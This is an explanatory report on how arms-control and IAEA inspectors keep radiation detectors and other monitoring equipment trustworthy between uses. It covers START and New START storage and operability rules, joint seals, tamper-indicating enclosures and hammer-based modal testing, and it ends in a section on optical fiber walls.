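# Keeping Inspection Equipment Trustworthy Between Uses: Seals, Joint Storage and Re-authentication

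## What authentication establishes, and when it can be lost

Many arms-control and nuclear-safeguards agreements depend on radiation detectors, cameras and other sensors to help one party judge whether another is complying. The host is the state or operator under inspection. The inspector is the party that relies on the readings, meaning both the organisation and the people it sends. The instruments are used on the host's territory and often stored there between uses, in buildings that the host owns and guards. An inspector therefore checks an instrument for hidden alterations before trusting it, and then has to judge how long that check remains valid after the inspecting side leaves. Most of the evidence on that question comes from treaties between the United States and Russia and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use their nuclear material only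 for peaceful purposes.

Two devices show the range of the problem. One is a portable neutron detector of the kind American and Russian inspectors used under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to see whether a cruise missile gave off more neutrons than its surroundings. Between inspections, which was most of the time, the detector sat switched off in a box in a storeroom at the point of entry, where the treaty required inspectors to arrive. The other device, a network monitor, is still only a proposal. It would be fixed to the cabling of a host's data center and record traffic between servers so that an inspector could check a limit on AI training. It would run day and night among the host's own technicians.

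### What each side checks

Authentication is the process by which an inspector establishes that a device is what its supplier claims and that its readings are true. A US government task force's working definition, recorded in *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), is that the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that the reported information reflects the true state of the item under inspection. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) divided the job into four findings: the design is sound, the assembly matches the design, the system functions as designed, and it contains no hidden feature that would let forbidden material pass as permitted. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set similar requirements for hardware and software in future nuclear treaties, which must work as intended and be free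 of tampering by malicious actors.

Confidence in authenticated equipment comes in degrees. Kouzes and Fuller proposed five levels, from 0 for an unauthenticated system to 4, and preferred level 3 for monitoring equipment. Kouzes and colleagues expected cost to rise faster than confidence, and thought no amount of spending could bring certainty. A gap in custody, meaning any period in which the host could reach the device unobserved, therefore reduces the inspector's confidence but need not eliminate it. It is hard to determine how much confidence is lost.

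Of the four findings, the absence of hidden features is the hardest to establish. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, described the "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment behave correctly during testing and give altered results in use. Performance tests will not find one, because the tester would have to stumble on the condition that triggers it, and Kouzes and Fuller point out that nobody has the resources to try every condition. The trigger could be almost anything the device can sense. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, give the examples of a set of GPS coordinates and a Bluetooth signal.

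START's rules for the neutron detector show how far a test falls short of authentication. The treaty text, in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, gave both sides the right to an operability check, a test that a device still measures within agreed limits. The inspectors took two background readings with a calibration source (radioactive material of known strength) at least three metres away. If the two readings differed by more than 30 percent of their average, they took a third, and if that one did not agree with the nearer of the earlier two, the detector failed. Next they put the source against the detector, took two more readings, and worked out the detector's sensitivity:

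S = (C − B) / (t × F)

Here C is the average reading with the source in place, B the average background, t the counting time, and F the neutron flux marked on the source. The detector passed if the two source readings differed by no more than 30 percent of their average, and if S differed from the laboratory value marked on the detector by no more than 15 percent of the mean of the two. The second rule allows S to be anywhere from about 86 to 116 percent of the marked value, so a detector that had lost an eighth of its sensitivity would still count as operable, which seems reasonable for a field instrument.

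But the operability check would not catch a detector that counts accurately in front of a calibration source but not in front of a missile. Under the same rules, the host's escorts took readings at up to four points that the inspectors chose, and compared each with a threshold equal to the background plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. If no reading exceeded the threshold, the missile was exempt from further inspection. A host trying to pass off a nuclear-armed missile as a conventional one would have needed only a switch that held the count down during these readings.

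The host runs its own check, called certification. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, describes it as the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. With the neutron detector, the host fears that it records more about a warhead than a count. With the network monitor, a host would presumably worry about trade secrets and customers' data. According to Brotz, authentication and certification both test whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

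"Authentication" can refer to data as well as equipment. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, distinguish the inspection of equipment from the cryptographic authentication of data, in which a system adds a digital signature or similar code to each record so that any later alteration can be detected. Kouzes and Fuller note that the IAEA has typically used the word only for data and called the work on equipment "vulnerability assessment". Signed data can pass through systems that inspectors do not trust. Tolk and colleagues report that at one or more installations it crosses the host country's own network and is stored on the host country's computers.

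A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. If someone feeds a false pulse into the cable between a sensor and the electronics that sign its output, the false reading gets a valid signature. Tolk and colleagues therefore want physical protection for the sensors, the cables that carry raw data and the stored cryptographic keys. The network monitor needs the same protection, because a valid signature on its traffic log would show only that someone with the right key had signed the log. It would not rule out that the host had copied the key or routed some of the traffic around the monitor.

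Physical protection of this kind relies more on showing intrusion than on stopping it. A seal is a tamper-indicating device fixed to an opening. According to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a seal doesn't need to keep anyone out and only has to leave a permanent and unambiguous record that someone got in. Because a seal on a lid doesn't reveal a hole in the back of the box, inspectors also use tamper-indicating enclosures. These are containers designed to show intrusion across their whole surface or volume, either by keeping a physical mark or by setting off a powered sensor. Tolk and colleagues consider an ordinary locked cabinet inadequate unless the lock and cabinet have been certified as a tamper-indicating enclosure or other measures give equal security.

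### Who gets it last

Suppose the inspector takes the neutron detector apart in private and is satisfied with it. The host then has to wonder whether the inspector added something, perhaps a recorder or a transmitter, so it examines the detector in private until it is satisfied too. But because the host has now handled the detector alone, the inspector's earlier examination counts for much less. If the inspector examines it again, the host has the same doubt as before. However many private examinations they arrange, only the party that goes last can be confident in the detector, because the other has a gap in custody.

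In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) framed the problem as "Who gets it last?" and observed that each side's traditional approach is to build the equipment and keep final access to it. Brotz uses the same idea to classify equipment as host-provided or inspector-provided, according to which party last had sole control of it. Under this rule, an ordinary commercial instrument that the host bought and had ready before the inspectors arrived is host-provided, whoever manufactured it.

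In practice, the host's claim to last access is stronger than the inspector's. MacArthur and colleagues note that the host wants total confidence that its secrets are safe, while the inspector asks only for "appropriate" confidence in the reading, though either can veto a design. Under Tolk's certification procedures, only trusted personnel have unsupervised access to equipment once certification is complete, and Kouzes and Fuller accept that the inspector never has the last private access before a measurement on classified material. Tolk adds that once a system has measured a sensitive item, inspectors cannot choose it at random and take it away for laboratory examination, so they may never get to examine it privately again.

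START's neutron detectors raised a milder form of the conflict, which the treaty addressed by replacing private access with joint presence. The host could partly disassemble a newly arrived detector and examine it by non-damaging methods, but only with the inspectors in the room. The inspectors could then run the operability check before leaving, so they had the last test on a device the host had not yet held alone. This leaves a narrower doubt about whether the inspectors would notice skilled tampering as they watched, since the operability check cannot find a hidden switch.

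### Where custody breaks

An authentication result describes a device at one moment. To rely on it later, the inspector needs grounds for believing that nothing has changed since, which arms-control engineers call continuity of knowledge. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that this is particularly hard to maintain for large equipment in a host's facility many miles from the border. The host has opportunities to tamper with the device from its first journey to its last day in use.

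Authentication can first be lost during shipment, when the device passes through the hands of carriers and customs officers. Haddal and colleagues say an inspector should also keep it in strict physical custody in hotel rooms. Ordinary electronics have some protection because a tamperer cannot easily know which customer will receive which unit. Safeguards equipment lacks that protection because it serves a niche market and its procurement reveals the end user.

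A neutron detector's longest gap between uses is often spent in storage. Tolk and colleagues require a sealed tamper-indicating enclosure for any idle equipment that unauthorised people might reach, including equipment stored outside IAEA-approved locations. Kouzes and Fuller are right to extend this concern to spare parts and reference sources, because a host that could tamper with both the detector and its calibration source could make the two errors cancel, so that the detector passed its operability check. They say that if stored equipment has not stayed in a protected state, the inspector must carry out some level of re-authentication, repeating all or part of the original process.

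Installation matters more for the network monitor. The device changes hands again, and strangers with tools are close to it. Haddal and colleagues point out that an adversary could use this opportunity to trigger something already hidden in the system, bypassing the inspector's earlier tests. Kouzes and Fuller say the inspector can either keep control or oversight of the device throughout installation or authenticate it afterwards.

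The two examples differ during routine use. When inspectors take out the neutron detector for a measurement, people from both sides are present, and the concern is mostly about what happened since the last inspection, such as whether someone swapped the software. The network monitor would run with no inspector in the building. Haddal and colleagues observe that most equipment faces a relatively low cybersecurity risk while in use, because its owner controls access. The reverse is true of safeguards equipment, because it runs in the operator's facility. They also report that the IAEA typically tests an unattended system for 90 days before installing it, to match the time it would then run between inspectors' visits. A network monitor on that schedule would run for about three months at a time with only the host present.

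Maintenance and repair create security gaps that are easier to overlook because everyone involved has a legitimate reason to touch the device. A software update may contain an alteration that the owner fails to detect, and a unit sent back to its vendor may return with different hardware. Haddal and colleagues advise inspectors not to send equipment back if they can avoid it. For instruments that the IAEA shares with a plant operator, Tolk and colleagues describe a stricter rule under which only IAEA personnel maintain the security-critical parts, and the operator may not touch the equipment without an inspector present. This closes the gap, but a failed unit may have to wait until IAEA personnel can travel to the site. Kouzes and Fuller recommend that the inspector re-authenticate equipment after any repair or upgrade.

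Removing a device from service carries a risk even though no one will rely on it again, because a retired unit is the easiest for an adversary to access. Haddal and colleagues note that an adversary could learn from it which seals the inspectors use, how they configure their systems, and whether an earlier attack went unnoticed. The adversary could then use this knowledge against the next device.

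### The adversary in the assessments

How much any of these gaps matters depends on the adversary. Before authorising equipment for safeguards, the IAEA requires a vulnerability review by its own experts or an assessment by an outside party. According to Tolk and colleagues, the assumed adversary in these studies is the facility operator, supported by the host nation. They call this insider extremely formidable. The operator owns the building, employs the guards and can bring in a national laboratory, so it has more time and better tools than a burglar would. It may also have a copy of the equipment to practise on. Under START, for example, the inspecting side had to hand over one of each model of detector, for purchase or examination, before first use.

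This is an assumption about what a host could do, not a prediction that hosts will cheat. In their 2012 proposal, MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties are sincerely committed to the agreement, but still have each side check the equipment. An honest host also has reasons to want a strict check. Tolk and colleagues observe that with an unauthenticated system, a data error or a third party's sabotage can bring a legitimate operator under suspicion of diverting nuclear material. The assumption about hosts applies to a data center with little change wherever the state that signed the agreement backs the company that runs the building.

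Arms-control practice and research suggest four ways to handle the risk that such a host will invalidate a check after it is made. Sealed joint storage prevents either side from reaching the device alone. For example, New START, the 2010 successor treaty, required in its *Annex on Inspection Activities* that representatives of both parties be present for access to stored equipment. Enclosures that reveal intrusion let the host be alone with the device, on the assumption that it cannot get inside without leaving evidence that the inspector will find. Random re-examination and replacement are based on the assumption that no check stays valid indefinitely. The inspector picks units without warning to take away or swap out, so a host that alters one cannot know whether it will be the next to go to the laboratory. Other designs base the judgement on several independent sources of evidence instead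 of any one device, so a host would have to corrupt all of them in ways that agree.

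## The case for sealed storage under joint control

The United States and Russia made sealed joint storage a treaty rule, first in START and then in New START. Under START, inspectors returning to a stored neutron detector set looked for signs of tampering and ran an operability check. If the set passed both, they used it without taking it apart. Inspectors who found a sound set in an intact container were required to use such a set.

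The best argument for sealed storage under joint control is that if neither side can open the container alone, the results of both sides' checks should still hold at the next visit. It then matters much less who handled the device last, and neither side has to repeat its checks from scratch, which a short-notice inspection doesn't leave time for. But the storeroom is in the host's country and the host employs the guards, so the argument depends on how well the detailed rules keep control joint.

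### A detector's path through START

The general rules are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which was START's inspection protocol. Each time inspectors brought equipment into the country, the host's escorts examined it in their presence to make sure it could do nothing unrelated to the inspection. An escort who objected to an item had to explain why, and the team leader could argue back. If they still disagreed, they recorded both views in a joint document, and the host could impound the item. Until the inspectors took it home, nobody could access it unless both sides were present.

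Each party had the right to keep equipment in a secure room at the other's points of entry, in containers with its own locks and seals. Access to equipment in ordinary storage also required representatives of both parties.

Annex 15 added special rules for neutron detectors. The parties agreed on them through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which they had set up to settle questions about carrying out the treaty. Under the rules as the US State Department published them, the inspecting side first handed over a sample set of each model it meant to use. The host then had 30 days to say whether it would allow the model, and no other detectors could come in until it agreed.

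The inspecting side then brought at least one set to each relevant point of entry and could store no more than three there. An American set held two neutron detectors, two electronic counters, tools, spare batteries and a calibration source that gave off about 3,000 neutrons per second, according to the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The host had five days to examine each set under supervision, including the partial disassembly. After the inspecting side confirmed that the detectors still worked, the sets went into what the annex calls tamper-proof containers.

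The inspecting side supplied those containers. A party that supplies a container knows the original condition of its walls, so it can check for patches and welds as well as broken seals.

An inspection team had to give at least 16 hours' notice before it landed. On arrival it could examine the containers and the detectors inside, with an escort present, and it had up to four hours to choose a set and confirm that it worked. The next step depended on what the team found:

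- If at least one set worked and its container was intact, the team used such a set.
- If all the containers showed tampering, the team could use an additional set that it had brought with it, once the host had examined that set and the team had confirmed that it worked. Either side could make the finding of tampering.
- If the containers were intact but none of the sets worked, the team could also turn to its additional set. It could put off naming the site it wanted to inspect for up to 12 hours while the host examined the replacement.
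- Any set that failed inside an intact container went back to the inspecting side's country. The inspecting side then had to tell the host what had gone wrong and how it would prevent a repeat.

The inspection timetable explains the four-hour limit on judging a device that has spent months in a rival's storeroom. For most inspections, the team could name its site as early as four hours after the planned arrival, and had to do so within 24 or 48 hours depending on the type of inspection. Until then, the host knew that an inspection was coming but not where. Fully re-authenticating the equipment in the storeroom would have given every site associated with that point of entry more time to prepare.

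The rules also made tampering risky. A host that altered one stored set out of three could not count on the inspectors choosing it. To be certain, it would have to open and reclose all three containers without leaving a mark. If each covert opening had, hypothetically, a 10 percent chance of leaving a trace that the inspectors would notice, opening all three would raise the risk of discovery to 27 percent. If the inspectors found traces on all three, the host would have gained nothing, because the team would use the set from its own luggage. An alteration that left the container intact but broke the detector would be worse for the host, because the inspectors would take the detector home and could dismantle it in private.

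START exempted the calibration source from the sample that the host could demand and allowed each team to bring one from home, so the source never had to be left in the storeroom. Even if the host altered a stored detector, it could not alter the source that inspectors would use to test it.

The protection was weaker once the team left the point of entry. At the inspection site, the inspectors had to confirm again that at least one detector worked. If neither did, they noted this in their report and continued without a measurement. A host with something to hide might therefore have preferred a broken detector to a working one. But it would have had to break both detectors in the set while travelling with the inspectors, and doing so a second time would have looked like a pattern.

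Together, these rules make it hard for a host to cheat and leave it little room for error. They assume that a covert opening is likely to leave a trace, but a state laboratory with seals to practise on might be able to avoid leaving one.

### Working through the short test

The arithmetic of the operability check shows what the inspectors learned in their four hours. All the counts here are invented.

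Suppose the inspectors take two background readings and get 100 and 120. The readings differ by 20 and average 110. The rule allows a difference of up to 30 percent of the average, or 33, so the readings agree and the inspectors record a background of 110. If the readings had been 100 and 140, the difference of 40 would have exceeded the allowed 36, and the inspectors would have taken a third reading. A third reading of 130 would have been close enough to the 140, and the background would have been the average of those two, 135.

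The procedure includes a third reading because neutrons arrive at random. If a working detector averages 100 counts per reading, two of its readings will differ by more than 30 percent about 3 percent of the time, and rejecting a good detector that often would be wasteful.

Suppose the detector averaged 2,000 counts against the source when the laboratory calibrated it, with the same background of 110, so the source alone accounted for 1,890. At the point of entry the inspectors get an average of 1,750, of which the source accounts for 1,640. Because the counting time and the strength of the source have not changed, the inspectors can compare the two net figures directly. The difference is 250 and the average of the two is 1,765, which makes a gap of 14.2 percent. The limit is 15 percent, so the detector narrowly passes, but it would have failed with an average reading below 1,737.

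Losing an eighth of its counts hardly affects how well the detector can test a missile. Under START's threshold rule, an object had to add 40 counts to a background of 100 to be noticed. A detector with seven-eighths of the sensitivity would record a background of 87.5, and its threshold would be about 37 counts above that. To reach it, an object would have to emit enough neutrons to add about 43 counts on a healthy detector, instead of 40, which is a small difference for a test meant to separate nuclear from non-nuclear objects.

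A short test can be enough if the only danger is ageing electronics or rough handling, because it catches any fault big enough to matter. The treaties relied on the sealed container to keep out deliberate alterations, such as a hidden switch, and used the test to look for ordinary faults.

### Cargo with two seals

Under START, continuous monitoring posts had a stricter form of joint custody. Monitors from the inspecting side lived beside a facility and watched its perimeter and gates, which took far more equipment than a travelling team could carry. The US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists surveillance systems, video motion detectors, computers and devices for authenticating data. All of it arrived as air freight and then had to cross the host's territory.

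The US State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*, START's Annex 7, required the inspecting side to send the host an inventory of every container's contents at least ten days before the aircraft landed. The host chose whether to examine the cargo at the point of entry, at an airport near the facility or at the facility itself. Escorts compared the contents with the inventory, and both sides signed a joint list of what had arrived. Until they signed, the cargo stayed in storage that neither side could enter alone.

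If the host examined the cargo before its last journey, the inspecting side repacked it, and each party then put its own seals on it. When the cargo reached the facility, the head of the monitoring team and an escort examined the seals together, and the monitors opened every container while the escort watched. The monitors could also watch the cargo being loaded whenever it changed vehicles, and could observe it inside the vehicles during unexpected delays.

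If a crate has only the inspectors' seal, the inspectors can tell whether the host has opened it, but the host can't tell whether the inspectors have slipped in a transmitter since the examination, because they could have replaced their own seal. If each side adds its own seal, each can check whether the other has tampered with the contents they both signed for. False accusations are also harder to make, because the two sides examine the seals together before anyone breaks them.

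Of all the arrangements in these treaties, this one came closest to solving the problem of who gets the device last, because neither party handled the cargo alone after the joint list was signed. But it only had to work for one journey. Once the monitors had installed the equipment, its security depended on their living next to it, and the host could still impound any item it thought was doing something other than monitoring.

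### What New START changed

New START kept joint access to stored equipment but allowed the host to supply the neutron detectors, which the inspecting side had supplied under START. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the two governments to agree to this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the newer treaty's equivalent of START's commission. Otherwise, the inspecting side still supplied the detectors. In practice, inspectors did use their own equipment. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that inspectors from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had recently taken detectors designed at Sandia National Laboratories to Russia for the first time.

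The rules for the two kinds of detector differ at almost every step.

| | START | New START, inspector's detectors | New START, host's detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines them before storage | Host, within five days | Host, within eight hours | Inspector, within an agreed time |
| Who supplies the storage containers | Inspector | Inspector | Host, with the inspector's seals |
| Use of a neutron source in checks | At each full check | At each full check | At the first check, then normally no more than once every two years |
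| What the source reading must match | Laboratory value marked on the detector | Laboratory value marked on the detector | Reading from the previous periodic check |
| If all containers show tampering | Inspectors use an additional set they brought | Inspectors use an additional set they brought | Inspectors re-examine the stored sets, with a delay of up to 12 hours |
| If no set works and the containers are intact | Inspectors use an additional set, and the failed sets go home with them | Inspectors use an additional set, and the failed sets go home with them | Inspection continues, and the host reports a possible cause |

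New START's changes to the rules for the inspecting side's own detectors mostly favored the inspectors. The host's examination shrank from five days to eight hours, which reduced its access to the device. If a stored set failed, the inspecting side still had to report the possible cause, but no longer had to say how it would prevent another failure. The inspecting side also gained control over how long each reading lasted. START had fixed the American counting time at 150 seconds, while New START let the inspecting side choose anything from 5 to 150. This control is useful because longer counts detect weaker sources. With the same threshold formula, an object would have to be about five and a half times as strong to be detected in a 5-second count as in a 150-second count.

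Seals also improved. START gave each inspector a roll of tamper-indicating tape, while New START's list for a team includes three rolls of tape, 100 uniquely identifiable seals and two sets of tools for applying them. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *On the Use of Tamper Detection Equipment* later gave the inspecting side the right to bring tamper detection equipment to points of entry, solely to put seals on the containers that held its own detectors. The parties negotiated this right separately, which suggests that at least one of them thought the original seals were not enough.

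New START made one general change that favored the host. START's protocol let the inspecting side provide the locked and sealed containers for equipment at points of entry. New START let the host provide them, though the locks and seals still belonged to the inspecting side. This spared the inspectors some shipping, but the host might have built the container. The container rule for the inspecting side's neutron detectors did not change, so the weaker arrangement applied to other equipment and to detectors that the host supplied.

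### Detectors supplied by the host

When the host supplies the detectors instead, it gives the inspecting side a sample of each model, with documents that explain its physics and design. The inspecting side has 30 days to accept or refuse it. The host then brings one to three sets to the point of entry. The inspectors may partly dismantle them, with the host present, and test them with a neutron source. They can then seal the equipment cases, which go into containers that the inspectors also seal, so an intruder would have to get past two layers of their seals.

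A host that builds its own detector has little reason to fear that it contains a foreign recorder, which removes most of the certification work. New START also used detectors for a narrower purpose than START had. A host that had declared an object on a missile or bomber to be non-nuclear had the right to prove it with a detector. An honest host would want that detector to work, since a broken one would leave its claim unproven. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the treaty's verification as less costly and complex than START's, and host-built detectors suit that approach.

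But a dishonest host would want a detector that reads low, and the rules for host-supplied sets give it more opportunity to supply one. Unless the parties agree otherwise, inspectors may use a neutron source only once every two years after the first examination. At other times they take two background readings and check whether these agree to within 30 percent. They compare the readings only with each other, so a detector that has lost half its sensitivity can still pass. If it used to read 100 and 120 and now reads 50 and 60, the difference is 10 and the average is 55, a gap of 18 percent.

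When the inspectors do use a source, the host provides it. They may use dosimeters to confirm that it emits neutrons, but a dosimeter can only roughly check whether the source has its agreed strength. The comparison is also looser than START's. If the earlier invented reading of 2,000 falls to 1,750 two years later, the drop is 12.5 percent of the earlier value and the detector passes. (The annex doesn't specify what the 15 percent is a percentage of, but 250 is less than 15 percent of either number.) Two years after that, the inspectors compare the new reading with 1,750, not with the original 2,000, so a further fall to 1,531 is also 12.5 percent and passes. START's rule compared every reading with the laboratory value. With a background of 110, the gap would have reached 28 percent by then, and the detector would have failed.

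Some of the allowance is needed for legitimate reasons, such as radioactive decay. The Russian equipment list permits a curium-244 source, which loses about 7 percent of its output in two years. Without a correction for this loss, even a perfect detector's reading would fall by about half the allowed amount between checks.

Who supplies the detectors matters most when something has gone wrong. If the inspectors brought the detectors and find that someone has opened every container, they can use a set that has never been in the storeroom. If the host supplied the detectors, the inspectors have no such set. They may take apart and test the devices from the opened containers for up to 12 hours, but then they have to decide whether to trust them. If the containers are intact but none of the host's detectors work, the host keeps the failed sets and investigates them itself, so the inspecting side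 can't examine them in its laboratory.

The inspecting side could refuse consent in the commission, or consent and still reject a particular model. These protections make the host-supplied track defensible as an option, but it would be a poor standard arrangement between parties that suspect each other, because it gives up both the fresh replacement and the independent source.

### The satellite receivers

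New START applied sealed custody, for a much shorter time, to the satellite receivers that confirm a missile silo's position. The host provides two receivers, and the inspectors test them at the point of entry against two surveyed reference points. The inspectors choose one point and the escorts choose the other. A receiver passes if its reading is within 12 seconds of arc of the agreed coordinates, or about 370 metres in latitude. The inspectors then seal the receivers in a case, which the escorts carry to the silo. There, the inspectors check the case for signs that it has been opened, and then an escort takes out a receiver and switches it on.

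Here the host owns and carries the device, and the inspectors rely on their own recent test and a fresh seal. That seems sensible protection for a gap of a day or so, especially as a false position would have to match the coordinates the host had already declared. But the remedy for a broken seal is weak, because the inspectors only record it in their report and the inspection continues.

### When the inspections stopped

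The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia blocked inspection visits in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission that November. The United States declared Russia out of compliance in January 2023, and President Putin announced in late February that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. START expired in 2009, so neither treaty's storage rules are now in force.

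The interruption shows a weakness in joint custody that is unrelated to the quality of the seals. If access requires both parties, a host can keep inspectors away from their own equipment by refusing to let them come. Any American detector still in a Russian storeroom in March 2020 would have been out of the inspectors' reach for almost six years when the treaty ended. If inspections had then resumed under the old rules, the detector could have gone back into use if its container was intact and it passed four hours of tests, because neither treaty set an age at which a sealed detector had to go home for a fuller examination.

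## The case for enclosures that reveal intrusion

The storage rules of START and New START relied on inspectors being able to tell whether a container was intact. A drill can bypass the seal on the lid (Smartt and Gastelum, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, 2015), so the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) extends the check to the container's entire surface, including the welds.

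A host might only have to reach one circuit board to fit the neutron detector with a hidden switch. If the board sat near the enclosure wall, a hole a few centimetres across could be enough. The host would then fill the hole, smooth it and paint over it. A tamper-indicating enclosure is worth having if hiding the hole is much harder than drilling it, or if something inside records the drilling before the host can hide it.

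### Materials that are hard to repair

The simplest enclosures use materials that an intruder can't easily restore. They are passive, so they need no power, but someone has to inspect them in person. The IAEA often uses anodized aluminum for camera and seal housings. An electrical or chemical process turns the metal's surface into aluminum oxide, which has a different texture and crystal structure from the metal underneath. A cut exposes the bare metal, and an intruder who fills the cut still has to rebuild an oxide layer that looks like the rest.

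The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets for a similar reason. The powder melts into a continuous skin when baked, so a dab of ordinary paint over a repair is likely to stand out. Smartt and Gastelum say only that the process makes attempted repairs "more evident", which is probably right.

Ceramic and glass shatter when an intruder tries to cut them, and the fragments are hard to put back together. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, built a seal with a ceramic body and a transparent coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so an inspector with a lamp can look for breaks in the glow. A brittle body suits a small seal better than a large cabinet in a working plant, where normal operations can scratch or break the cabinet.

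Surface size limits the use of other materials too. Some seals have particles of hematite, an iron mineral, scattered through the plastic. Drilling disturbs their pattern, which image-processing software can compare with an earlier picture. Smartt and Gastelum consider this practical for a small seal but not for a wall or a large cabinet panel. An intruder's mark must be large enough, relative to the surface, for an inspector to notice it.

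Some developers have tried to make signs of tampering more obvious. Nuclear Engineering International describes a material from Sandia that changes color like a bruise when someone damages it. The material uses L-DOPA, a chemical found in the human body. An inspector would not have to decide whether a faint line was a scratch or a repair. The researchers followed IAEA guidelines, though the IAEA was not a customer for the work.

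### Comparing a container with its own past

Inspectors can't repaint a container that belongs to the host and may not be allowed to coat it, but they can measure it on successive visits and compare the results. For metal containers, one option is an eddy-current scan. The inspector passes a coil carrying an alternating current over the wall, which induces small circulating currents in the metal. Their strength depends on the metal's conductivity and how readily it magnetises, which both vary slightly from place to place. Cutting, drilling, plugging or re-welding the metal changes this pattern.

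Comparing scans of storage containers would have been useful under New START, which let the host provide most of them. But a second scan shows only what has changed since the first. If the host had already built a removable panel into a container's wall, the first scan would have recorded the panel as normal.

The IAEA uses a laser scanner on the same principle. It maps a container's surface in three dimensions, including pits, cracks and dents, and a later scan shows whether someone has cut the container and welded it shut again. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes this as the newest sealing technology then in use, applied to the weld that closes a container. Inspectors can also wrap an object in several layers of printed plastic film, shrink the film with heat and photograph the overlapping patterns to compare at the next visit.

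These methods all require access to the surface. An inspector can't scan or photograph the back of a cabinet that stands against a wall, or the underside of a container too heavy to lift. Vibration might help, because striking a container at one point sets the rest of it moving.

### Striking a container with a hammer

A crack changes how a bell rings, and engineers use modal testing to measure the same effect when they look for damage in structures. White, Daborn and colleagues at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether the method could show that someone had interfered with a closed container (*The Use of Modal Testing within Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement Verification*, 2014). They were mainly concerned with warheads and warhead parts, but also proposed using it for monitoring equipment.

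The researchers built nine nominally identical metal containers, each about one cubic metre in volume, with a heavy base, a lighter cover bolted on top and an access door. An operator struck a container with a hammer that measured the force of the blow, while sensors on the surface recorded the acceleration in three directions. Dividing the acceleration by the force at each frequency gives a curve that doesn't depend on how hard the operator hit, at least over the range of forces in the study. The peaks in the curve are the container's resonances, and their position and height depend on its mass, stiffness and damping (how quickly it loses energy).

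Measurements at eight points gave 72 curves for each container, covering frequencies up to 1,000 hertz. One person could take these measurements in about ten minutes after a few hours of training. An expert had needed about four hours to choose the eight points, and the operator had to place the hammer and sensors within 5 millimetres of them each time.

An expert overlaid pairs of curves and compared them by eye. A program also compared all 72 curves from one measurement with all 72 from another and calculated two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the shapes agreed and one for the amplitudes. The researchers set thresholds for these scores by repeatedly measuring an untouched container. Scores above 0.95 for shape and 0.96 for amplitude counted as no detectable change, and scores below 0.93 for shape and 0.94 for amplitude counted as a major change. Scores in between counted as a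 minor change, which might be due to the operator.

| What differed between the two measurements | Shape | Amplitude | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.96 | Baseline |
| Different engineers set up and measured | 0.94 | 0.95 | Minor |
| Container moved, then returned to its place | 0.95 | 0.96 | Minor |
| Cover bolts loosened and retightened to specification | 0.94 | 0.95 | Minor |
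| Part of the internal fittings removed | 0.95 | 0.97 | No detectable change |
| Holes in the container patched with gauze | 0.91 | 0.93 | Major |
| Heavy test object placed inside | 0.90 | 0.93 | Major |
| Another container of the same design | 0.78 | 0.79 | Major |

The method easily distinguished the containers, so a host could not have swapped one for another undetected. It also detected the holes, about 5 to 20 millimetres wide, and the gauze patches over them. The evidence on drilling is weaker than it looks, because the curves that White and colleagues published to illustrate the damage came from two different containers, one drilled and one not, and any two of the containers would have produced different curves anyway. A gauze patch is also a crude repair. The researchers expected other repairs to give different results, and a welded plug of the same metal might be harder to detect.

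The method did worst at the joint where an intruder would normally go in. Loosening and retightening the cover bolts gave exactly the same scores as a change of engineers on an untouched container. The method detected no change when the team removed some of the fittings, although they had to unbolt the cover to reach them. An inspector relying only on the automatic scores would have passed a container that someone had opened, partly emptied and closed.

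Having an expert compare the curves by eye worked somewhat better. When the team removed the access door and put it back, the curves measured near the door visibly changed. Moving a container changed its curves only below 200 hertz, and the rest still identified the container. But comparing curves this way is slow, and two experts could disagree about a small difference.

White and colleagues then tried to make use of the weakness at the joint. They took a small container with a rubber gasket and four bolts and tightened the bolts to 2, 3 and 4 newton-metres. Loosening and retightening the bolts changed the curve at each setting, most clearly at the lower ones. They suggest designing containers whose joints never go back together in quite the same way.

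This was a first laboratory trial, and nobody in it was trying to deceive the inspector. A host could measure a container before opening it and then adjust the bolts until the curves matched. The team had not yet tested the effect of temperature, which would matter in a poorly heated storeroom, or of damage to the underside. For now the hammer test looks most useful for giving some evidence about the walls, alongside a seal that covers the lid, where the test is weak.

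### Optical fiber in the walls

A builder can make an enclosure's wall work like a seal by winding optical fiber through it. A strand of glass or plastic carries light around corners and over long distances, and cutting it stops the light. If the windings are close enough together, a drill is very likely to hit one.

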